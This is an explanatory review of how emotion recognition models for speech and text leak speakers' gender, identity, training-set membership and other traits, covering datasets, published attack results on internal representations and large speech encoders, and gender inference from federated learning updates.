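# What emotion recognition from voice and text reveals about people beyond their emotions

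## What does an emotion recognition system do, and where can private information escape?

Emotion recognition software assigns a person an emotion, or a position on an emotional scale, based on their speech, writing or other signals. It grew out of affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect, respond to or imitate emotion. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reports that employers, hospitals, carmakers, recruiters, advertisers, schools and police forces all use it, and describes a long dispute over whether it works. Most systems assume that six basic emotions cover all human feeling, a theory many researchers reject.

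A program that is poor at telling fear from surprise can still hold a lot of information about the speaker, because the recording it starts from reflects their sex, age, accent, health and identity. Researchers call it leakage when someone can recover such information from a system whose task did not require it.

### From a sentence to a label

For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, Livingstone and Russo (2018) had 24 Toronto actors say "Kids are talking by the door" in eight ways: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. The words express no emotion and are the same each time, so the difference between the angry version and the sad one must be in the voice.

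A microphone turns the voice into a waveform, a list of thousands of air-pressure measurements per second. Software then computes acoustic features from it, usually pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate), loudness, and the spectrum (how the sound's energy spreads over low and high frequencies). Anger and happiness tend to come with higher, more varied pitch, more force and faster speech, while sadness usually brings lower pitch, a narrower pitch range and slower, quieter speech. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, sampled pitch and loudness every hundredth of a second in 1,440 of the actors' spoken clips. At ordinary emotional intensity, pitch varied most in the surprised versions.

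eGeMAPS, a standard set of voice features, summarizes a whole utterance in 88 numbers, such as the average pitch and how much the loudness varies. Another common method measures the energy in 40 frequency bands every ten milliseconds, which gives about 300 rows of 40 numbers for a three-second sentence.

The model next turns the input into a representation, a list of numbers from which it makes its prediction. The network in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2019) passes the rows through layers that pick up short local patterns, then through layers that carry information along the sentence. It averages the result over time, so sentences of any length produce a list of the same length. A small classifier then scores each possible emotion label from that list, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction.

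Newer systems usually start with a large speech encoder that someone else has trained. WavLM and HuBERT learned by filling in masked stretches of recordings, and Whisper learned by transcribing speech. Their representations are also larger. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares the 88 eGeMAPS numbers with a 1,536-number representation of the same utterance from wav2vec 2.0, an encoder of the same family. No one chose what each of the 1,536 numbers represents. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) notes that emotional tone and speech sounds remain mixed together in encoders like HuBERT and WavLM.

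Systems process text in a similar way, without the acoustics. Early ones looked words up in lists that link vocabulary to emotions. Later ones represented each word as a fixed vector, typically of 300 numbers. Models such as BERT produce 768 numbers per word and take the surrounding words into account, so "sick" gets different numbers in "I feel sick" and "that trick was sick". A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples then assigns the emotion label. One widely used collection of such examples, GoEmotions, consists of English Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five readers with any of 27 emotions or "neutral" (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026).

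General-purpose language models can now label emotion from an instruction alone. Dutta (2026), in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, transcribed speech automatically, had a language model mark each transcript as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a smaller text model on the results. A voice system may well include a text system like this, in which case there is also a transcript containing any names and addresses the speaker mentioned. Language models can also be badly wrong. In one example from Dutta, Google's Gemini 3 labelled a clip as happy when all six human annotators had heard fear, and its explanation (a bright, "smiling" voice) was also wrong.

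### Categories and scales

Emotion labels are either categories, such as anger or sadness, or ratings on scales. The most common scales are valence, from negative to positive, and activation (often called arousal), from calm to excited. Anger and delight both score high on activation but fall at opposite ends of the valence scale. Some datasets add dominance, roughly how much in control the speaker sounds.

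The scores come from listeners' ratings. In MSP-Podcast, which *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes as the largest speech emotion dataset, at least five people rate each clip from 1 to 7, and the clip's score is their average. Jaiswal and Mower Provost divide these scores into low (up to 3.75), middle (up to 4.25) and high (above 4.25). Ratings of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 average 4.2, which is in the middle class, but if one listener changes a 5 to a 6, the clip moves to the high class.

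An emotion recognition system learns to predict what emotion other people hear in a voice, which may differ from what the speaker felt. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that people identified the intended emotion from sound alone 40.9% of the time in CREMA-D, a collection in which actors perform six emotions. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Labels for a speaker's sex or identity are much more reliable, since the collectors usually know whom they recorded, so an attacker trying to predict those has a more reliable target than the emotion classifier has.

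### Four places where information can escape

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) treats privacy as a game between users who publish data and an attacker who obtains that data, or something derived from it, legally or illegally. Even a company that holds the data lawfully counts as an attacker.

The raw input is the recording or the typed message. The service operator has it, as does any cloud provider that processes it for the operator, and an eavesdropper may intercept it between the device and the server. *Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* (2020) focuses on the provider: a user who agrees to have a voice command carried out has not agreed to further analysis, yet Amazon holds a patent on inferring emotion and mental health from users' voices. The extra analysis takes little effort. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) explains that the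 same acoustic features can feed separate programs that estimate age, gender, identity, health or ethnicity.

One remedy is to compute the representation on the phone and send only that, which partly hides the words. But anyone who receives or intercepts the representation can still train a classifier on it. Jaiswal and Mower Provost assume the attacker also has a copy of the network that produced it, which seems fair because a network that runs on every customer's phone is hard to keep secret.

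In federated learning, recordings stay on users' devices and only changes to the model, called updates, go to a server. Each device calculates an update that makes the model fit its owner's speech better, so the update depends on that speech. The server's operator sees these updates, and *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes researchers who inferred a speaker's gender from the updates of emotion models.

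The final stage is the output label, which goes to whoever ordered the analysis, such as an employer or an advertiser. Engineers have mostly overlooked it. Of the 62 technical papers on privacy in emotion recognition that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed, 39 described the input data as sensitive, but very few described the inferred emotion that way. Jaiswal and Mower Provost note that the outputs of emotion models often correlate strongly with gender and race, so the label can also hint at those traits.

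Someone who buys the data later may get several of these at once. The buyer of a bankrupt company's archive does not have to break in, and can combine the archive with other records and run models on it that did not exist when the speakers consented. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) lists price gouging, stalking and identity theft among the threats for speech technology in general.

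### Three things an attacker may want to know

Attribute inference, which some papers call "property inference", means predicting a personal characteristic, such as gender or age, that the person did not disclose. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's version, the attacker collects recordings from speakers whose gender is known, runs them through the copied network to get representations, and trains a classifier to predict gender from those representations. The attacker then applies the classifier to strangers' representations. The emotion model does not need to have been trained on gender labels, and in their experiments the attack succeeded well above chance.

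Membership inference means working out whether a given person's data helped to train a model. In the classic method, the attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data, and so knows which recordings went into each one. Models tend to give more confident scores to examples from their own training data. The attacker trains another classifier to detect this difference in the shadow models' scores, then applies it to the target's scores. The output is therefore one of the places where private information can escape. Jaiswal and Mower Provost consider whether a speaker was in the training set at all, rather than whether a single recording was. If the set came from counselling sessions, finding that a person was in it reveals that they had counselling.

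Identification attaches a name to a voice. The attacker compares a recording with a database of known speakers and looks for the closest match. Even when the closest match is the wrong person, the recording can still help identify the speaker, since placing the right person among the ten nearest out of a million narrows the search greatly. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* ranks several kinds of speech information by how much they reveal about identity. The distribution of pitch revealed the least, followed by linguistic style, then the mix of speech sounds, and purpose-built speaker representations revealed the most.

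A defence against one kind of privacy attack may do little against another, so *VoxGuard* (2025) measures "user privacy", the difficulty of re-identifying a speaker, separately from "attribute privacy", the difficulty of inferring traits such as gender or accent. Inferred traits can still help identify a speaker, since knowing someone's age and accent shortens the list of people a voice could belong to.

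### Why emotion is a hard case

Personal information is much harder to discard in emotion recognition than in some other tasks. A program that only detects the word "stop" has little use for the speaker's age, but an emotion recognition system relies on pitch, loudness and pace, which also differ between people.

Major and Chatterjee expressed each RAVDESS actor's pitch relative to that actor's own neutral reading, expecting this to cancel the difference between men and women. But women's adjusted pitch was still higher, and the pattern across emotions differed by sex. Individual habits mattered as well. For average loudness at ordinary intensity, emotion and the other general factors in their statistical model explained 51% of the variation, and accounting for how each actor varied raised this to 85%. The actors were 24 professionals reading two set sentences, so the exact figures will not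 carry over to everyday talk, but there is little reason to expect untrained speakers to be more uniform.

Culture has a similar effect. Livingstone and Russo cite substantial evidence that people recognise emotions more accurately when the person expressing them belongs to their own cultural group, which suggests that expression differs between cultures. Jaiswal (2023), in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*, adds personality, physiology and stress to these influences. As for health, the low, slow, quiet delivery of acted sadness is close to what a clinician might notice in a depressed patient. Dutta tested whether a speech model pre-trained for emotion would help detect depression in recordings of clinical interviews.

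Correlations in the training data can also lead a model to encode private traits. If the women in a training set happen to receive higher activation ratings than the men, a speaker's sex helps predict the label, so training will strengthen whatever in the representation tracks sex, even though nobody intended the model to learn that trait.

### How to read an attacker's score

Accuracy, the share of all cases a classifier gets right, is a poor guide when the groups differ in size. Of 100 speakers, let 80 be men and 20 women. A classifier that always outputs "man" is right 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%, and it has learned nothing. Unweighted average recall (UAR) corrects for this by taking the share of each class that the classifier gets right and averaging over the classes:

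UAR = ½ × (men correctly classified ÷ all men + women correctly classified ÷ all women)

The classifier that labels everyone a man has a UAR of ½ × (80/80 + 0/20), or 50%, which is chance level for two classes. A classifier that gets 60 of the men and 15 of the women right has a lower accuracy, 75% instead of 80%, but its UAR is also 75%, well above chance. With three classes, such as low, middle and high activation, chance is 33%. An attack with a UAR of 52% has therefore recovered almost nothing about gender, but the same score for activation would be a real but modest result. UAR also varies more when a group is small. In this example, classifying one more woman correctly raises it by 2.5 percentage points.

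### The recordings behind the experiments

Most of the experiments on voice draw on a handful of collections.

| Collection | Speakers and size | How the emotion came about |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, 10,039 utterances | Pairs perform scripts and improvised scenes |
| MSP-Improv | 12 actors, 8,438 utterances | Mostly improvised scenes, some built around fixed sentences |
| MSP-Podcast | Over 1,500 speakers, 151,654 utterances (release 1.11) | Natural speech from published podcasts |
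| MuSE | 28 students, 2,648 utterances | Unscripted answers to personal questions, during exams and again afterwards |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors aged 20 to 74, 7,442 clips | 12 fixed sentences in six emotions |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors aged 21 to 33, 7,356 recordings, including song and video | Two fixed sentences in up to eight emotions |

Acted collections allow clean comparisons because the same person says the same words in each emotion, but *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) cautions that performances like those in RAVDESS may miss the complexity of spontaneous speech. For privacy research, the number of speakers matters at least as much as whether the speech is acted. IEMOCAP has thousands of utterances but only five men and five women, so a gender classifier that does well on it has been tested on only ten people. RAVDESS is of almost no use for studying age. Some collections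 also have few annotators. Six people rated IEMOCAP, while nearly 2,000 rated the part of MSP-Podcast that *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) used. MSP-Podcast has grown from 237 hours at release 1.11 to about 409 hours in the version Dutta describes. Jaiswal and Mower Provost used the 13,555 utterances from it that came with the speaker's gender.

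## What does an emotion model's internal representation reveal about the speaker?

During training, an emotion model predicts an emotion, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to what human listeners heard. Training doesn't use the speaker's gender, but researchers have found plenty of information about it in the internal representations of text models, voice models, and the large speech encoders that newer systems are built on.

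### Why emotion training leaves gender in place

A little information theory makes the problem precise. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal* (2026), an audit of general-purpose audio models, defines the leakage of a sensitive attribute S, such as gender, from a representation Z as

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the attribute before an attacker sees the representation, and H(S|Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. With equal numbers of men and women, H(S) is one bit, so the leak ranges from zero bits, when the representation gives no information about the speaker's gender, to one bit, when it reveals the gender with certainty.

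An adult's gender can usually be identified almost with certainty from a voice recording, so an emotion model starts with nearly all of that information. Its layers can lose the information but cannot add to it, since everything they compute comes from the recording. Training rewards only information about the emotion label, so two networks that predict emotion equally well get the same score even if one has discarded gender and the other has kept it. A network is also unlikely to discard gender by accident, because emotion and gender show in the same features of the voice. Researchers who want to remove this information have to add a training penalty for keeping it, which only partly works.

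An attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on how much a representation reveals about the speaker. If a classifier correctly identifies gender for 73% of a gender-balanced group, the representation contains at least 0.16 bits of information about gender. At 95%, it contains at least 0.71 bits. A failed attack doesn't show that the information is gone, because a better attack might still recover it.

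*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that a network can learn information that has little to do with its training task. One model in the study predicted the star rating of a Yelp review from its text, a task closely related to emotion recognition. A second network, trained on the values in that model's last layer before the output, identified which of 137 reviewers had written a review 33% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most prolific reviewer. Ratings hardly correlated with reviewers in this data, so information about who wrote a review would have done little to improve the first model's predictions.

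They also trained a gender classifier on photographs of faces that all belonged to one race, then tried to predict race from its representations of faces of four races. The predictions were correct for about 61% of the images, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. This was almost as accurate as using a classifier trained on all the races. The network had no examples of racial differences to learn from, but the features it used for faces in general were enough to distinguish the races. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already recovered writers' demographic traits from the intermediate representations of text classifiers.

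Knowing the speaker can also help a speech emotion model score well. Many emotion collections contain a few actors who each perform every emotion, and a random split puts the same actors in the training and test data. A model can then do well by learning how each actor sounds when angry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained seven published model configurations twice, once with a random split and once with every test speaker held out. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower when the speakers were new. The largest drop was on SAVEE, which has only four speakers, where one network's accuracy fell from 88% to 25% (chance is 14%). On EARS, which has 107 speakers, another network's accuracy still fell from 80% to 50%.

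Baah-Mensah and Owusu call this gap speaker memorisation, which claims a little more than their experiment shows. Some of the published recipes made altered copies of each clip before splitting the data, so near-duplicates ended up in both the training and test sets and inflated the random-split scores. Duplicates cannot explain the whole gap, because a system built on wav2vec 2.0 used no altered copies and still lost 14 points on RAVDESS. But a model that has learned how three people sound when angry will do badly on a fourth even if nobody could identify a speaker from its representation.

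Emotion also shows up in models built only to recognise who is talking. *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2025) examines three widely used models of this kind and finds that their representations capture emotional style, so much that it interferes with grouping recordings by speaker.

### Voice, words and both together

Jaiswal and Mower Provost were the first to compare how much an emotion model's representation reveals about the speaker when the input is voice, words, or both. They trained separate models for activation and valence on four datasets, and always tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Two of the datasets have no results for words, because MSP-Podcast came without transcripts and the automatic transcripts of MSP-Improv contained too many errors.

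The table gives their results before any attempt at a defence. Every figure is a UAR, so chance is 50%.

| Input | Collection | Gender, activation model | Gender, valence model | Membership, activation model | Membership, valence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | MSP-Improv | 69% | 56% | 71% | 70% |
| Voice | MSP-Podcast | 71% | 60% | 73% | 71% |
| Voice | IEMOCAP | 73% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
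| Voice | MuSE | 72% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Words | IEMOCAP | 62% | 61% | 59% | 62% |
| Words | MuSE | 64% | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| Both | IEMOCAP | 74% | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Both | MuSE | 73% | 64% | 76% | 71% |

(The running text of the 2019 paper gives different numbers for MuSE. Jaiswal corrected them in the later dissertation, and they now match the table.)

The gender columns come from a classifier trained to predict gender from the representation. Jaiswal and Mower Provost also ran a more realistic attack, training a separate network on other recordings whose speakers' gender was known. Their privacy metric is 1 minus the attacker's UAR, so 0.5 means the attacker is guessing and 0 means the attacker is always right. For the IEMOCAP activation model with voice input, the metric was 0.30, which corresponds to an attacker UAR of 70%. Across the table, the attacker's UAR was usually within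 a few points of the classifier's.

These leaks are moderate, since an attacker with a UAR of 70% still misjudges about three speakers in ten. They may be limited partly because Jaiswal and Mower Provost rescaled each speaker's acoustic features to a common average and spread before training, which removes some of the difference between a deep voice and a high one. Gender was still detectable after this correction, and a system that has heard only one sentence from a stranger might leak more because it has much less speech to base the correction on.

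Activation models leaked more gender than valence models in every row, and for voice the gap was 11 to 14 points. A likely explanation is that excitement shows in pitch and loudness, which differ between the sexes, whereas whether someone is pleased or upset comes through better in the words. The emotion scores on IEMOCAP are consistent with this. Voice predicted activation better than words did (67% UAR versus 52%), while words predicted valence better (65% versus 60%). A company that needs only valence could therefore expose less about speakers' gender by requesting only that, although gender prediction at 62% on IEMOCAP is still well above chance.

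In models trained to recognize activation, text revealed less about a speaker's gender than voice did, but it still revealed some. In IEMOCAP, the scripts may be partly responsible. Each session pairs a man with a woman, and just over half the utterances are scripted, so men and women may have had different lines. Scripts cannot account for all of the leakage, though, because MuSE is unscripted and gender leakage from its text was still 64% in the activation model.

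Jaiswal and Mower Provost conclude that leakage compounds when a model uses both voice and words. That seems right for valence on IEMOCAP, where leakage is 62% for voice, 61% for words and 68% for the two together. For activation it rises from 73% to 74%, which is hard to distinguish from noise with ten speakers.

Membership inference worked about as well as gender inference on the activation models. The emotion model was trained on recordings from three of five groups of speakers, along with some recordings from selected people in the other two. The attacker knew who in the fourth group had contributed, used their representations to learn how to recognize contributors, and then tried to identify the contributors in the fifth. For these people, the attacker used recordings that the model had never trained on. With voice input, the attacker reached 71% to 75% on the activation models.

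Switching from activation to valence barely reduced membership leakage. On MuSE, it fell only from 75% to 72%, while voice-based gender leakage fell from 72% to 58%. Whatever marks a familiar speaker in the representation must be largely separate from gender. The IEMOCAP figures deserve the least weight because the dataset's ten speakers are split into five groups of two. MSP-Podcast, which has far more speakers, gave a similar 73%.

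### How much the attacker has to know

Jaiswal and Mower Provost gave their attacker a copy of the emotion network. In *Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli (2023) studied an attacker who knows less. Their emotion model was VGG16, a network designed to classify photographs. They fed it spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's energy spreads over time and frequency. Trained on IEMOCAP to recognize four emotions, it was right 63% of the time. In their scenario, the user's device runs the first part of the network and sends the result to the cloud, and an attacker intercepts it on the way.

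The attacks differed in whether the attacker's model belonged to the same broad family as the target (convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters), whether it had the same architecture, and whether it had trained on the same data or on RAVDESS. The combinations make five levels of knowledge, from a complete match to no match. The table gives the share of speakers whose gender the attacker identified correctly. Random guessing scored 49%.

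| Attacker's network | Trained on IEMOCAP, like the target | Trained on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (same as the target) | 95% | 82% |
| VGG19 (a close relative) | 78% | 73% |
| ResNet50 | 59% | 63% |
| DenseNet121 | 53% | 51% |
| LSTM (a different family) | not tested | 52% |

Attackers who knew that the target was an emotion model, and trained to recognise emotion as well as gender, got much the same results. The highest score was again 95%. The matching attacker scored 13 points lower without the right training data, while attackers without the right architecture scored up to 42 points lower. Taken at face value, these results suggest that keeping a network's design secret offers some protection.

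That reading is open to doubt. From the description, the convolutional attackers seem to have learned to detect gender in ordinary spectrograms, where they were right at least 91% of the time, and to have received the intercepted numbers only afterwards. A DenseNet121 trained this way would be seeing a format it had never encountered, so its 53% would show that the formats did not match, and the representation could still contain a lot of information about gender. Song and Shmatikov's attacker avoids this problem by running labelled examples through the target's encoder and training on the output, which requires no knowledge of the architecture. Anyone who can install the app and feed it recordings could try the same thing. The 51% to 53% figures therefore come from a weak attacker, and a developer should not rely on them.

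The 95% figure also needs qualifying, for a different reason. Alsenani and colleagues intercepted the output of the first pooling layer. In VGG16, only two layers of small filters come before it, and the pooling just halves the height and width of the picture. The device therefore sends out a stack of filtered, half-size copies of the spectrogram. The filters were first trained on photographs, and training on a few thousand utterances may have changed them little. Gender is easy to recognise in these copies for the same reason it is easy to recognise in the recording. The figure mainly shows that a device that stops processing this early sends something close to the recording itself. It is much weaker evidence of what a network learns from being trained on emotion.

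When they moved the interception point deeper into the network, leakage tended to fall but stayed above chance, and they recommend doing more of the processing on the device. Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested the last representation before the emotion classifier, where gender could still be predicted, with scores of 56% to 74%. The two studies used different networks, features and measures, so the gap between those scores and the 95% can't be attributed to depth alone.

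The attacker's accuracy in inferring gender varied with the emotion in the speech. When the attacker had the right architecture but the wrong data, accuracy was 88% for sad speech, 87% for neutral, 86% for happy and 66% for angry. Alsenani and colleagues suggest that calmer speech is more vulnerable to the attack, which is plausible, since shouting raises a man's pitch towards the range of a woman's. But their evidence for a general rule is thin. Accuracy was almost as high for happy speech, which is not calm, as for sad speech. When the attacker had neither the architecture nor the data, accuracy was slightly higher for angry speech (63%) than for sad speech (62%).

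Models given a hand-made set of features, including pitch and voicing, generally leaked more about the speaker than models given spectrograms. For a ResNet50 attacker with IEMOCAP data, the figures were 62% and 55%, respectively. Whether the actors were improvising or reading a script made no significant difference.

### What the large speech encoders contain

Both studies trained fairly small emotion models themselves. Many developers who build on a large speech encoder keep it frozen and train only a small network on top to recognize emotion, so the encoder retains whatever information it held about the speaker.

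Feng, Hebbar and Narayanan (2023), in *TrustSER*, measured how accurately a speaker's gender could be predicted using seven speech encoders. For each, they trained a small network on the frozen encoder's output to predict emotion, then trained a network of the same design to predict gender. Averaged over IEMOCAP, CREMA-D, MSP-Improv and MSP-Podcast, gender accuracy ranged from 92.2% for Whisper Tiny to 98.4% for WavLM Base+. They note that smaller models did slightly worse, but size and accuracy were only loosely related. APC, the smallest with 4 million parameters, reached 95.6%, more than Whisper Tiny, which has 8 million.

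These figures are far higher than the 70% or so that Jaiswal and Mower Provost found, partly because the gender network used the encoder's output directly, bypassing the layers that had learned emotion. The figures apply to a system that computes the encoder's output on the phone and sends it to a server for the remaining processing. If the phone also ran the small network and sent only its final numbers, gender might be harder to infer. Feng and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

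Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) looked at more than gender in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses only a weighted sum of its inputs, on each layer of three speech-recognition encoders: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. The recordings were English clips from Common Voice, a public collection recorded by volunteers, and the test speakers were not in the training data. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the probe identifies with how often it is right when it names that group, then averages across groups.

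| Attribute | Whisper | HuBERT | Wav2Vec2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 groups) | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Accent (5 groups) | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.544 | 0.190 |
| Age (5 groups) | 0.397 | 0.375 | 0.354 | 0.199 |

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work on speaker-recognition models and reports the same order, with gender easiest to predict, then accent, then age. It adds that a linear classifier is enough for gender, while age and accent often need a more flexible one. The age row may therefore understate how well a determined attacker could predict age. Even so, an F1 of 0.4 over ten-year age bands is too low to tell someone's age reliably.

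Each attribute was easiest to read well past the input. In Whisper, which has 24 layers, sex was most readable at layer 9, age at 13 and accent at 17. This is compatible with Alsenani and colleagues' finding that leakage was greatest in early layers, because later layers cannot add information about the speaker. A peak in the middle means only that a simple probe can read the attribute more easily there. These peaks do weaken the case for processing more on the device, at least for encoders like these, since a phone that ran the first third of Whisper and sent off the result would be sending it at about the point where a linear classifier reads sex best.

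Bourrel and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether speech recognition uses these attributes. In one test they shifted the representations of men's clips inside Wav2Vec2 until the probe at the next layer classified 99.87% of them as female, up from 8.09%. The rate of misrecognised words barely changed, from 36.76% to 36.88%. So an attribute can be easy to detect and still matter little to the task. This means that changing what a probe detects may not make speech recognition fairer in any way users notice. The attribute is still a privacy risk, because an attacker only needs to be able to detect it.

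### Models that listen for depression

The same question is more pressing for systems that screen for illness, where the output is already sensitive. *Assessing Privacy Risks of Attribute Inference Attacks Against Speech-Based Depression Detection System* (Esposito, 2024) uses a large clinical dataset to extend the approach to a depression detector that takes both audio and words as input. It covers white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, and black-box attacks, in which they cannot. Attackers inferred gender, age and level of education with 59% to 68% accuracy, even from ten seconds of speech.

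*Novel Frameworks for Systematic Assessment of Privacy Risks* (2025), a University of Glasgow thesis that covers both emotion recognition and depression detection, reports that attacks on the depression detector were 51% to 68% accurate. An accuracy of 51% is close to chance for gender, but it would be a real leak for an attribute with more than two groups. The whole range is well below the 95% from the emotion model's early layer. The attacks also covered education, which people do not usually expect a voice sample to reveal.

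Speaker identity may be the larger problem in this setting. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed* (2026) tests whether high-scoring depression detectors have learned to recognise the illness or the patients. One fine-tuned wav2vec model reached 97.65% accuracy on depression when the same speakers appeared in training and testing, and its representation also identified the speaker 90.95% of the time. Among the variants tested, only models that could also tell speakers apart scored very high on depression, and the others did markedly worse. A clinic that chose a detector by its benchmark score on data with overlapping speakers could easily end up with the one that is best at recognising individual patients. The correlation does not prove that each model relied on identity, but scores also fell when the test speakers were new, as they did for the emotion models that Baah-Mensah and Owusu retrained.

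### Whether the emotion labels alone are enough

All of these attacks use the representation, which holds hundreds of numbers per utterance, but an employer or advertiser may receive only the emotion labels. One label can reveal very little about gender or age, since men and women of all ages get angry. A long series of labels for the same person could reveal more.

Volkova and Bachrach (2016), in *Inferring Perceived Demographics from User Emotional Tone and User-Environment Emotional Contrast*, tested something close to this on Twitter. They ran an emotion classifier over nearly 25 million tweets from 10,741 users and the accounts those users followed, mentioned or retweeted. For each user they worked out the share of tweets that expressed each of six emotions and three sentiments (positive, negative and neutral). They then compared each share with the same share among the user's contacts:

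Δ = (user's share − contacts' share) ÷ (user's share + contacts' share)

If 30% of a user's tweets are sad and 10% of their contacts' tweets are, Δ for sadness is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.5. A value of zero means that the user and their contacts post sad tweets at the same rate. Volkova and Bachrach report that these nine contrasts predicted a range of traits well without using any of the words in the tweets. Users they classed as younger, childless or on lower incomes expressed more sadness than their contacts, and users they classed as dissatisfied with life expressed more anger.

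The study's weakness is how it identified users as young or poor. Twitter profiles do not list age or income, so the study used models that predict these traits from the words in a user's tweets, trained on 5,000 profiles that crowd workers had judged by eye. The emotion classifier also works from the words of tweets. If certain words make one model predict "young" and the other "sad", the two outputs will correlate whether or not young people are sadder. The trait models were also not very reliable. The gender model agreed with 84% of the crowd workers' judgements, but it was right only 58% and 66% of the time on two collections that took gender from users' blogs or names.

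The study therefore shows that a profile of emotion labels predicts how a model would describe a person, which may be all that matters to an advertiser. It is less certain whether the profile predicts what the person is really like. The study also covers only writing, with several hundred tweets per user and the user's contacts for comparison. A call centre that stores an emotion score for each call an employee takes would have a series of similar length within months, but it would compare the employee with other employees instead of contacts.

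## Does keeping recordings on the user's device stop the leak?

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the training data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for photos and typed text, which people produce on their phones and may not want to upload. The same reasoning applies to speech, and *Fuzzy-FedAvg* (2026) still presents the method as an answer to privacy concerns in emotion recognition.

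McMahan and colleagues warned from the start that the updates can reveal information about the user's data. If a model's input is a list of the words someone typed, the update changes only the parameters for those words, so anyone who sees it can tell which words they were. McMahan and colleagues also noted that an update can never contain more information than the data it came from, and expected it usually to contain much less. Researchers have since tested how much less it contains for speech.

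### One round of training

The server picks some of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own recordings and sends back the result. The server combines the results into a new model, which it uses to start the next round.

Training relies on gradients. A parameter's gradient measures how fast the model's error rises as the parameter increases, so the client moves the parameter the opposite way, by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate (η). In the simpler way of combining updates, FedSGD, client k sends its gradient gₖ and the server takes the step:

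new w = old w − η × Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × gₖ

Here w is the parameter, nₖ is the number of recordings on client k, and n is the total across all clients in the round. Suppose w is 1.00 and η is 0.01. One phone has 30 recordings and a gradient of 3, and another has 10 recordings and a gradient of −1. The weighted average is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, so the new value is 1.00 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.98.

In FedAvg, each client takes several steps by itself and sends its altered parameters wₖ, which the server averages:

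new w = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

If the first phone ends at 0.94 and the second at 1.02, the new value is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 1.02 = 0.96. FedAvg needs far fewer rounds, which matters when phones have slow connections.

FedAvg clients never send a gradient, but the server can work out an approximate one. It knows the old value because it sent it, and it knows the learning rate and the number of steps because it set them:

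approximate gradient = (old w − client's w) ÷ (number of steps × η)

If the first phone took two steps, its average gradient is (1.00 − 0.94) ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3. The individual gradients may have been 3.2 and 2.8, but the server can calculate only their average. It can do this for every parameter in the model.

### Reading gender from an update

A raw update is a huge table of numbers with no obvious connection to a voice. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) inferred speakers' gender from such tables using shadow models, the imitation models used in membership inference. Their attacker simulates federated training on public emotion recordings by speakers of known gender and saves each update with the speaker's gender. The attacker then trains a classifier on these examples to tell men's updates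 from women's, and runs it on updates from real users. The attacker needs to know the network's design and training settings, but every participating device has those.

The researchers used three datasets, IEMOCAP, CREMA-D and MSP-Improv, and kept four emotions. Each dataset in turn served as the users' private data, while the attacker had the other two. They trained the emotion model, a small network with two hidden layers, on six types of input: a hand-designed set of 988 acoustic features and the outputs of five pre-trained speech encoders. IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv have too few speakers to simulate many phones, so the researchers split each speaker's recordings into ten parts and treated each part as a separate device.

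The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct guesses across the six input types. Each guess used a single update.

| Private collection | Speakers in it | Speakers in the attacker's collections | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 103 | 82–95% | 79–94% |
| MSP-Improv | 12 | 101 | 88–97% | 80–94% |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 22 | 73–87% | 70–84% |

The attack was right more than 70% of the time for every input type. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues call these figures unweighted average recall (UAR) in their text, but their tables report plain success rates. The two measures should be similar because the collections are nearly balanced between men and women. A follow-up study measured UAR at 78% to 93% for two of the input types.

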